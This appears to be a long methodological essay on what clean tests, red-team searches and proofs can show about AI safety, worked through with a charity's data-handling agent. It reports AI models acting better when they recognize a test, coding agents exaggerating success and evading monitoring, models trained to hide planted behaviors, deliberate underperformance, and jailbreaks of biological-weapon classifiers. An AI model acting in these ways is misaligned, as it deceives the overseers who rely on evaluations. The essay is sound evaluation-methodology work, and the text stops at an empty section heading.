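A clean run of a given length is weaker evidence against an elevated rate of harm when the harm is rarer. To update on a clean run, readers multiply their previous odds of the elevated rate by the probability of a clean run at that rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on all 520 has a ratio of 0.07, so someone who started at even odds should give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

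Testers need about −ln *τ* / [*p*(1 − *r*)] clean tests to reach a chosen ratio *τ*. Kaur derives *τ* from how bad each of the two possible errors would be. *τ* is 0.01 for a regulator who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

Rearranging the formula shows that, with at most *N* tests, no clean result can reach *τ* for harms rarer than about −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)]. At 100,000 tests, which Kaur takes as the practical ceiling, a clean result cannot halve the odds of an elevated rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not assert that any particular harm is this rare, since the rates for chemical or biological misuse, for example, are largely unmeasured. If a harm is this rare, a larger benchmark would not help, and the developer would need a different kind of evidence.

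Kaur sets out the required sample sizes as a "claims ladder", with *r* at 0.5:

| Claim after a clean run | Elevated rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has some 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the elevated rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
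| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The charity's 10,000 clean tests support every claim in the 1-in-1,000 column, but they support only an upper bound in the 1-in-10,000 column.

Claims about odds are narrower than they sound. After 458 clean tests, the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate have fallen tenfold. But such a run would occur only about 1% of the time at a 1% rate and about 10% of the time at a 0.5% rate, so it is surprising under both, and the true rate may well be lower than either. An author who reports a shift in odds should therefore name both rates and not write "ten times more likely to be safe", which would be an overclaim.

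Kaur also argues that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts, this is true when the elevated failure rate is above about 0.13%, and at 1% a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 tests, so a single failure also favors the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. A clean run outweighs a failure that favors the higher rate only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

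### Eight public test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used suites with two standards. The harder standard is detecting that a new model's harm rate is half that of an older one. When the older rate is 1%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With SafetyBench, the largest suite in the audit at 2,100 questions, they would have a 59% chance. The chance would be 23% with AdvBench and 15% with XSTest, which has 250 prompts. If the older rate is 8%, half of the suites are large enough.

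The easier standard is to rule out a given harm rate for a single model. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a 1% rate, meaning that a model with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. None is large enough to rule out a 0.1% rate. A model with that rate would have a 59% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure and a 73% chance of doing so on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

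These results concern only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates, based on sparse published estimates, and did not assess the quality of the prompts. Two of the suites do not measure how often a model produces harmful output, since XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Considerable changes to the assumed rates would alter the exact percentages, but not the broad finding that such suites are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare ones.

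The mathematics behind the boundary is sound and, as Kaur says, elementary, but it depends on conditions that an author should check. The trials must be roughly independent, and the scoring rule must stay fixed. A stricter grader that also counts borderline answers would find a higher rate and might lift a harm above the boundary, but the claim would then cover borderline answers too. The ceiling of 100,000 is a choice, generous for prompts that people write by hand but low for automated replays of old conversations. Williams and colleagues ran up to 300,000 replays for one model, and at that size the boundary for halving the odds falls to about 1 in 216,000. Kaur applies the same formula to red-team campaigns, where a skilled attacker may learn far more from each trial, and leaves open how well such methods work for very rare harms.

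### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft software engineers reached a similar limit decades earlier. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that regulators do not accept any catastrophic failure in the combined service life of all airplanes of a type. That requires a failure rate of no more than about one per billion flight hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby draw on a result by the software researchers Littlewood and Strigini. After *n* hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without a failure is only about 50%. A simple version of the argument starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the next *m* cases are also clean is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is about one half when *m* equals *n*. By this formula, after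 the charity's 10,000 clean tests, there is about an even chance that the next 10,000 drafts will be clean, and about one chance in six that all 50,000 of a year's emails will be.

Engineers would need about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years, to support a claim of one failure per billion hours. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing on this scale is infeasible.

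Airliners still win approval because engineers also examine how the software was designed and built. Suppose this makes them 95% confident that the software has no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with the test results and assumes the least favorable failure rate for the remaining 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby report that after *n* hours without a failure, the engineers can expect another 10*n*. The formula gives at least a 96% chance of 10*n* more hours without a failure, compared with about 9% for someone who starts with no information.

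The tenfold gain makes a gradual introduction possible. If a new airplane type flew 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough for that year, and each year of safe flight would then provide evidence for the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that early passengers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the first day.

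Almost all of the 96% comes from the engineers' prior confidence, which would give 95% with no tests, so the method is little use without good grounds for that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that nobody can currently justify it for machine-learned systems, because the inner workings of these systems are too opaque. They recommend surrounding the AI with simpler software that engineers can examine. The charity could use the method for the filter that removes bank details, but it has no basis for claiming the tenfold gain for the agent.

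### From the test distribution to deployment

Every bound so far applies to the test distribution, the population of cases from which the testers drew. Kaur argues that such a bound alone does not limit the failure rate in deployment. A model might always fail on one kind of input and never on any other. If that kind is very rare in the test distribution but makes up nearly all inputs in deployment, the tests will probably find no failures, yet the model will fail nearly all the time once deployed. Only an assumption linking the test distribution to deployment can rule this out.

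The charity could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose only 10 of its 10,000 test tasks were mass mailings, and the agent discloses data in 20% of mass mailings and in no other tasks. The failure rate on the test distribution is 0.02%, which is within the bound, and there is about a one-in-nine chance that none of the ten test mailings discloses data. If mass mailings make up 60% of next year's work, the agent will disclose data in 12% of its drafts. Staff can guard against this by calculating a separate bound for each type of task. For ten mass mailings with no disclosures, the bound is 26%, so staff can see that the tests provide almost no evidence about mass mailings.

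Bloomfield and Rushby add that even for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, valid statistical testing is very demanding. Testers must draw cases at random from an accurate profile of real use and reproduce the real environment. The future must also resemble the past, but software updates or accumulated data can prevent this.

Public benchmarks are not designed to meet these conditions. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts might still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

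A developer with access to real traffic can measure how well the linking assumption holds. For example, Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI's test of previously troublesome prompts recorded no extremist content from any of four successive models. In production, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and from 0.8 to 4.6 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These rates are low, but the test detected neither increase.

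Williams and colleagues investigated why some forecasts based on replayed conversations were wrong by replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic after its release. This separated errors caused by outdated conversations from errors caused by an unrealistic test environment. The test environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was off by a factor of 21. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

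Outsiders rarely have such traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tried making predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared them with OpenAI's production data. On average, the predictions were within a factor of about three. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents' work, such as misreporting which tasks are complete, than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it is a poor basis for claims about an agent like the charity's.

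Sampling real use removes much of the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of exaggerating success and of evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions each. If the sessions were independent, sampling error would put each rate between roughly 1.7% and 2.3%. The sessions came from one public dataset and the author's own organization, so applying the figures to other companies still requires a linking assumption. This kind of evidence is also available only after the agent is in use.

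### When the model recognizes the test

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test violates the linking assumption, even if the tasks are a perfect sample. Suppose the charity's agent never discloses data when it detects a test and behaves normally the rest of the time. If it detects half of the 10,000 tests, only 5,000 results are informative, and the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. If it detects 99% of them, only 100 results are informative, and the bound is about 3%.

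Williams and colleagues showed that models can already identify most conventional tests when asked. Models bring the subject up less often on their own. In the same study, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 27% of tests for scheming, compared with about 0.02% of production conversations. A model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic also checks whether models recognize tests without saying so. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator examined the model's internal signals, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of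 evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the 43% cannot be used to correct a failure rate. The audit underestimated misbehavior in real use if awareness made the model more careful, but overestimated it if the model became careless because nothing seemed to be at stake.

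In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, and the earlier Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

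*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar production situations, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. So how many tests a model recognizes may matter less than what it believes each test measures.

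Authors need to measure how evaluation awareness affects their own test results, for example by running the same tasks with and without a cue that reveals their purpose. If they haven't measured the effect, they should record it as unknown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly does this by listing, among its limitations, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. But readers can easily overlook a limitation in a separate chapter, so the caveat belongs beside each rate it affects.

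### What a sampling label should record

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each clean result. Reporting even the most basic entries would improve on current practice. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate published with the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the nine reports said how strongly the results were correlated. The entries below are enough for most readers to recalculate a bound and judge where it applies.

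| Entry | The charity's agent |
|---|---|
| Population and selection | Past requests from the charity's staff, drawn at random |
| Unit | One task with one draft |
| Tests and failures | 10,000 and 0, with no runs excluded |
| Clusters | No shared templates; correlation between requests from the same person unknown |
| Checker | Caught 40 of 50 planted disclosures |
| Bound | 3.75 in 10,000 at 80% sensitivity; one-sided, 95% confidence |
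| Thinly tested cases | Mass mailings: 10 tests, no failures, bound of 26% |
| Linking assumption | Future requests will resemble past ones; not yet checked against real use |
| Evaluation awareness | Effect on disclosures not measured |

A poor sentence for the charity's report would be: "Extensive testing shows that the agent discloses confidential data less than 0.03% of the time."

A corrected version would read, "In 10,000 tasks drawn at random from past staff requests, our checker flagged no disclosures. If the checker catches 80% of disclosures, as it did in a trial, the rate on such tasks is below about 4 in 10,000 (95% confidence). The sample included too few mass mailings to support any claim about them, and we do not know whether the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test."

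## Claims that rest on a failed search for flaws

Suppose the charity hires a security firm to trick its agent into disclosing confidential data, and the firm finds nothing. As with the search for Flight 447's beacons, the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the firm was to find a leak if there was one. A clean report is good evidence against a leak if that chance is 90%, but weak evidence if it is 5%, because the firm would then almost always write the same report about an agent that leaks.

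The effort put into a search does not by itself establish how likely it was to find an existing flaw. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for security incidents, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Even a search that large can rule out only the incidents its method would have recognized.

### What makes a search a severe test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, holds that a test gives a good indication that an error is absent if it did not detect the error but very probably would have if the error were present. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, splits this requirement into two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have had little chance of passing so well if it were false. A red-team report of no flaws always meets the first condition, but meeting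 the second takes separate evidence that the red team would probably have found a flaw if there were one, which reports seldom give.

Mayo rejects the view that a sincere attempt to find flaws is enough for a severe test. A team may try as hard as it can with tools that could never have found the flaw. The word "severe" comes from Karl Popper, and some readers take him to mean that sincerity is enough. Severity also differs from probability, since it measures how well somebody has tested a claim. A fixed thank-you letter with no donor data is very unlikely to leak anything, even if nobody has searched it for leaks.

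Mayo also warns against testing a claim against only one rival. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favors the hypothesis that 90% are white over that rival by an infinite factor. But it provides almost no evidence about whether the true figure is 90%, 30% or 100%. Similarly, a search that rules out one kind of leak leaves other kinds untested.

### The trial is the campaign

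Kaur's likelihood ratio for clean benchmarks also works for red teams, with one change. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If *n* independent campaigns all fail, readers should multiply their odds that the model is unsafe by

[(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

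Here *n* counts campaigns, not prompts. An expert who sends a hundred requests, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial must start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favor is to count individual requests.

The table shows what the formula gives for some illustrative rates, most of them Kaur's. None is an estimate for a real red team.

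| Search that finds nothing | Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 520 prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.77 |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 10% | 0.00002 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 0.13 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 |

One failed campaign from the second row provides about as much evidence as 4,400 failed benchmark prompts at the first row's rates. It also provides slightly more evidence than all five campaigns in the fourth row combined, although every campaign has the same 90% success rate against unsafe models. A team that can get any model to misbehave provides no evidence when it fails, because its failure is equally unlikely whether the model is safe or unsafe. The attack success rates that developers publish correspond at best to *q*<sub>1</sub>,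 so they cannot show how much evidence a failure provides.

*q*<sub>0</sub> is hard to estimate because doing so requires a model that everybody accepts as safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which can only understate the evidence. No estimate is needed for a flaw that either exists or does not, such as a leak, if staff reproduce every leak that a team reports. No team can then succeed against an agent that has no leak, so *q*<sub>0</sub> is zero and the formula reduces to the chance that every campaign misses the leak. Mayo's severity is one minus that chance.

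### A planted leak in the donor agent

The charity can measure *q*<sub>1</sub> with a positive control. Staff make a copy of the agent with one deliberate fault, so that it reveals an anonymous donor's name whenever a request mentions the date of the gift. Five teams each spend three days attacking the copy, and four find the leak. Six other teams each spend three days attacking the real agent and find nothing.

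If a team has an 80% chance of finding such a leak, the chance that all six miss it is 0.2<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.006%. But the 80% is an estimate from only five control campaigns. Its one-sided 95% lower bound (Clopper-Pearson) is about 34%, and at that rate the chance of six misses is about 8%. Another approach is to treat every find rate as equally likely at first, update on the five campaigns, and average the chance of six misses over the updated distribution. This gives about 0.8%, more than 100 times the first figure.

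More campaigns of either kind would help. If 16 of 20 control campaigns had found the leak, the lower bound on the find rate would be 60%, and the chance of six misses at that rate would be 0.4%. Six more campaigns on the real agent, if they also found no leak, would bring the 8% below 0.7% and require less than half as many extra campaigns.

The probability that the agent has such a leak differs from the 8% because it also depends on how likely the trustees thought a leak was before the search. If they started at even odds, they should now put the probability at no more than about 7%. If they started out 90% sure of a leak, perhaps because the previous version had one, the probability could still be as high as 42%.

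All these figures assume that the teams fail independently. Six teams from one firm may share a checklist and its blind spots. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the checklist could never lead anyone to the leak, the chance that all six teams miss it is at least 10%, and hiring more teams from the same firm will not bring it below that. The same problem arises if an agent recognizes every campaign as a test and behaves well for that reason. Kaur points out that the results then all depend on one shared factor, so together they provide less evidence than the sum of what each would provide alone.

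The control campaigns also have to resemble the real ones. People search longer when they know there is something to find, so staff should assign the 11 teams at random to the copy or the real agent without telling them which one they have.

The 0.006% and the 8% apply only to leaks like the planted one. A three-day campaign cannot find a leak that appears only after weeks of correspondence, however good the team is. The charity's report might therefore read: "Six teams attacked the agent for three days each and found no disclosures. In a trial, four of five such teams found a leak we had planted. We have not measured how well they find other kinds."

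### Seeded faults and overlapping finds

Planting a single leak measures only how well teams find that leak. To cover a wider range, staff can plant many different leaks, a method software testers call fault seeding. Suppose they plant 20, and a team finds 15 of them along with 3 real ones. If the real leaks are as easy to find as the planted ones, the team has found about 75% of those too, so there are about four in all and one remains. When a team finds no real leaks, this method always gives an estimate of zero, even if the team found only a few of the planted ones. A report of a failed search should therefore include the percentage of planted leaks the team found.

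The 75% average doesn't show whether different teams miss the same leaks. Each team might independently have a 75% chance of finding each leak, in which case six teams would all miss a given leak only 0.02% of the time. Or every team might find the same 15 leaks and miss the other five, in which case a quarter of such leaks would go undetected however many teams searched. Staff can distinguish these cases by having a second team search for the same 20 leaks and checking whether it misses the same ones.

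Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws a search missed without planting any faults. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch carry marks. Suppose one team finds 12 leaks in an early version of the agent, and a second team, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's leaks, so its 10 are probably about half of the total. That suggests 20 leaks, 4 of which neither team found. The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the same easy leaks, which increases the overlap and makes their searches look more complete than they are.

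If neither team finds any faults, there is no overlap to calculate with, so capture-recapture can support the clean result only indirectly. For example, the charity could cite what share of the faults in the early version the same teams seem to have found.

### Audits of models with planted behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted faults in language models on a larger scale. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They combined two methods of planting each behavior with two methods of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then investigated each one and named ten suspicions. It succeeded if a separate model judged that any of the ten matched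 the planted behavior. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best extra tool, which used a helper model to write many varied text openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Access to the model's internals helped less, and one method of steering the model toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't help the auditor, because it used them too little, couldn't distinguish the useful evidence from noise, or failed to form a suspicion from the evidence. Tests of search power should therefore measure the whole campaign rather than each tool separately.

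How the behavior was planted mattered more than which tool the auditor used. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in about 85% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The overall average implies a rate of only about 31% for models that had learned from example conversations. A developer that used document-trained models as its positive control could badly overestimate its chance of finding behavior learned from conversations.

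Find rates also varied between behaviors. Using chat alone, the auditor identified the behavior that *AuditBench* calls Animal Welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but Defer To Users in only 17 of 64. At the average rate of 60%, six independent runs would all miss a behavior 0.4% of the time. At the rate for Defer To Users, all six would miss it about 16% of the time. A different tool, which supplied transcripts of staged scenarios, did slightly worse than chat overall but found Defer To Users in 41 of 64 runs. Combining two mediocre searches that miss different behaviors may therefore be more useful than running one good search twice.

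Sheshadri and colleagues measured success only on models that had a flaw to find. Since the auditor always had to name ten suspicions, its success rate does not show how often it would raise a false alarm about a harmless model. A developer would also need that false-alarm rate before treating an auditor's report of no flaws as evidence that a model has none.

### Forecasting what a larger search would find

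If a search of 1,000 requests finds no harmful replies, a search of 100,000 might still find one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the result of the larger search from the smaller one. Their method uses the randomness in a model's replies. A request that the model refuses once may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply, and researchers can often calculate that chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. So even when every request fails, they can often tell how close each one came to succeeding.

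Let *p* be the chance that a request gets a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues found that, for the riskiest request in every *n*, −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly linearly with ln *n*. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a chance of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the linear trend means it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in *n*. The riskiest request in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about 1.7%.

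The researchers tested the method on requests, written by another model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in sets of 100 to 1,000 and forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter most because they give developers false confidence.

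The method predicts what more requests of the same kind would achieve. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies, or users whose requests change over time. They also did not test forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times as large as the evaluation. If the charity used the method, it could estimate what an attacker might achieve by sending many similar requests without trying new approaches.

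Searches that optimize their requests to cause a failure have other weaknesses. Jones and colleagues note that these searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice. The searches can also miss real failures by optimizing the wrong part of the input or getting stuck before they reach the worst case.

### Bug bounties compared with an automated red team

A developer can also compare two searches for flaws on the same target. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways past such safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the company's February goal of building an internal method that found at least as much as the hundreds of participants in its bounty combined.

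The bounties in the comparison ran from April 20 to September 11 and used eight questions that the classifiers should block. Anthropic then ran an automated red-teaming system with the same questions against three generations of classifiers, which made 24 combinations of question and classifier generation. The system matched the best human submission in one combination and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

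*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a bounty in which testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight questions, weaker ones for three, and apparently none for the remaining four. If this bounty was part of the comparison, the automated system must have found something for at least three of those four, since it tied with the humans only once. After the bounty, Anthropic could truthfully have written that 430 hours of testing had produced no jailbreak for four of the questions, but that would have been poor evidence that none existed.

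Nobody knows how many jailbreaks both methods missed, so the comparison does not give the fraction of jailbreaks that either one finds. Anthropic also designed and scored the contest itself, and its criterion, whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", leaves room for judgment. But the result is lopsided enough to show that the bounties seldom found the worst flaw available, at least on these questions.

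### When weak elicitation looks like inability

A claim that a model lacks an ability also rests on a failed search. Testers look for a way to make the model succeed, and this effort to bring out its full ability is called elicitation. If they try only a plain prompt and the model fails, it may lack the ability or the prompt may have been poor.

Suppose the charity wants to claim that its agent cannot use the dates and amounts elsewhere in the records to work out who made an anonymous gift. Staff give the agent one try at each of 20 such puzzles, and it solves none. An agent that could solve each puzzle 5% of the time would fail all 20 about 36% of the time. Yet a thief who let that agent try one puzzle 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one correct answer, though the thief would still have to recognize which answer was correct.

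Professional testers can also leave basic methods out of a search. In an October 2024 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts and letting the model reason in writing before answering. The company believed that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. This belief may well be right, but it rests on the company's judgment of the search rather than a measurement.

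To measure how well testers can elicit an ability, developers need a model that has the ability but does not normally show it. They could train a copy of the agent to solve the puzzles only when the prompt contains a secret code word, then give it to testers who do not know the word. If the testers recover the ability four times out of five, their failure to find it in the real agent is evidence that the agent lacks it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models with known abilities, but almost none report how often their procedures bring those abilities out.

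Such a control may be too easy if the real model deliberately underperforms. In *AuditBench*, models trained more robustly against confessing were harder to audit. A control should therefore resist elicitation about as strongly as the developer fears the real model might, but nobody has a reliable way to know how strongly the real model would resist.

A success is much easier to interpret. In Kaur's analysis, if a procedure has a 1% chance of reporting an ability that isn't there, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the ability exists by 100.

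Inability claims also become harder to support as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk. The inability claim should carry the label "judgment", with the tests the model failed listed as partial support. A safety case that depends on this claim needs another argument ready for when the model passes those tests.

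### What a search label should record

A label for a claim that rests on a failed search needs the usual entries, plus some that let readers estimate how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed. The simplest of these is the search budget. The author should give it in working hours or compute for each campaign, because a total doesn't show how deep each campaign went.

The label should state exactly what access the searchers had. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red-teamers found more sophisticated vulnerabilities when they had deeper access, including unprotected versions of its models and early prototypes of its safeguards. A search that finds no flaws is weaker evidence if the searchers had only a chat window. This is true even if real attackers will have no more access than that, because attackers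 have more time.

A search is adaptive if the searchers change their approach in response to what they see. Later adaptive testing has often broken published defenses, so a label should indicate whether the searchers used a fixed list of requests or designed their attacks for the system being tested.

The stopping rule matters because a developer can keep testing until a campaign finds nothing. Suppose each campaign has an 80% chance of finding a leak, and after each find the developer blocks only the exact requests that worked. The leak remains, but at least one of the first five campaigns has a 67% chance of being clean. By Mayo's standard, that clean campaign is poor evidence, because the procedure would probably have produced one even with the leak still there. Many statisticians who use likelihood ratios reply that the reason for stopping is irrelevant once all the data are known. The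 two sides need not disagree in this example, because the full record would include the campaigns that found the leak. The label should therefore give the stopping rule and list every campaign.

| Entry | The charity's agent |
|---|---|
| Target | Any request that makes the agent disclose confidential data |
| Budget | Six campaigns of three days, one team each |
| Access | Teams could send requests and read drafts, but not see the agent's instructions or code |
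| Adaptivity | Teams adapted to the agent's replies; no shared notes |
| Positive control | 4 of 5 campaigns found one planted leak; lower bound on find rate 34% |
| False alarms | Staff tried to reproduce every reported leak |
| Stopping rule | Three days, fixed in advance; no campaigns excluded |
| Result | No disclosures; chance of missing a leak like the planted one about 8% at the lower bound |
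| Not covered | Other kinds of leak, including any that take more than three days to appear |
| Expiry | After six months, after any change to the agent, or when a better search method appears |

The expiry entry is needed because searchers improve. Anthropic says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, who keep adapting. The six months in the table are a judgment, and a shorter period is safer for systems that attract skilled attackers. The charity can check the last condition by keeping the copy of its agent that contains the planted leak. If a new automated tool finds that leak in an hour, staff should run the tool on the real agent before they cite the old result again.

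## Claims that rest on a proof or a built-in limit

To claim that its agent cannot read donors' payment details, the charity needs a constructive guarantee, which a database rule can provide. Staff block the agent's account from reading the bank account and card fields, then run a program that compares every permission in the database with the rule. The list of permissions is finite, so the program can check all of them.

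Every constructive guarantee has four parts: an exact property, a mathematical model of the system, assumptions that connect the model to the real system, and the checker and hardware that people have to trust. A fault in any of them can leave the real system unsafe even if the proof has no mistakes.

### How a system can fail while its proof stays correct

The proven property may be weaker than it looks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an experiment in which a language model had to translate a false statement into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The statement was that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. In another study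 they cite, an AI agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but its versions were faithful to the originals only 60.5% of the time.

An ordinary test can catch some of these problems. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a theorem about a complete Linux program. The theorem specifies how every run that reaches the program's main function must end, but it allows a run to crash during start-up. A program that always crashed during start-up could therefore satisfy the theorem, but a single successful run on a real machine rules out that possibility.

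A formal model may not match the system it describes. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that keeps copies of the database etcd in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method. Tolmach and Klaus report that this model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the real code.

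Testing can narrow this gap too. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A theorem about such a copy is a constructive guarantee, but its premise that the copy matches Python rests on sampling. If 30,000 random inputs show no mismatch, the copy may still differ on 1 input in 10,000, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

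A more reliable approach is to model the processor's instructions and prove the property for the compiled program, which also removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip's proof does this, but it still assumes that the program runs on one specific type of processor, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The second assumption could be false on a server that runs out of memory, and the theorem would then not apply.

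The proof checker is usually the least worrying part of a machine-checked proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it hardly matters if an AI writes nonsense proofs, because the checker is a small, verified program that will reject them. But the checker accepts whatever definitions it is given. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built small Lean files that appear to prove falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three of them pass every automated check, including a second, independent checker, and a reader can catch them only by reading the statement and its definitions. Two others rely on an unproved axiom or placeholder, which Lean will list on request.

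Hardware can also break a guarantee when the proof covers the results of instructions but not how long they take. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack in which one program infers another's secrets from timing differences caused by the processor's predictions about which instructions come next.

### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

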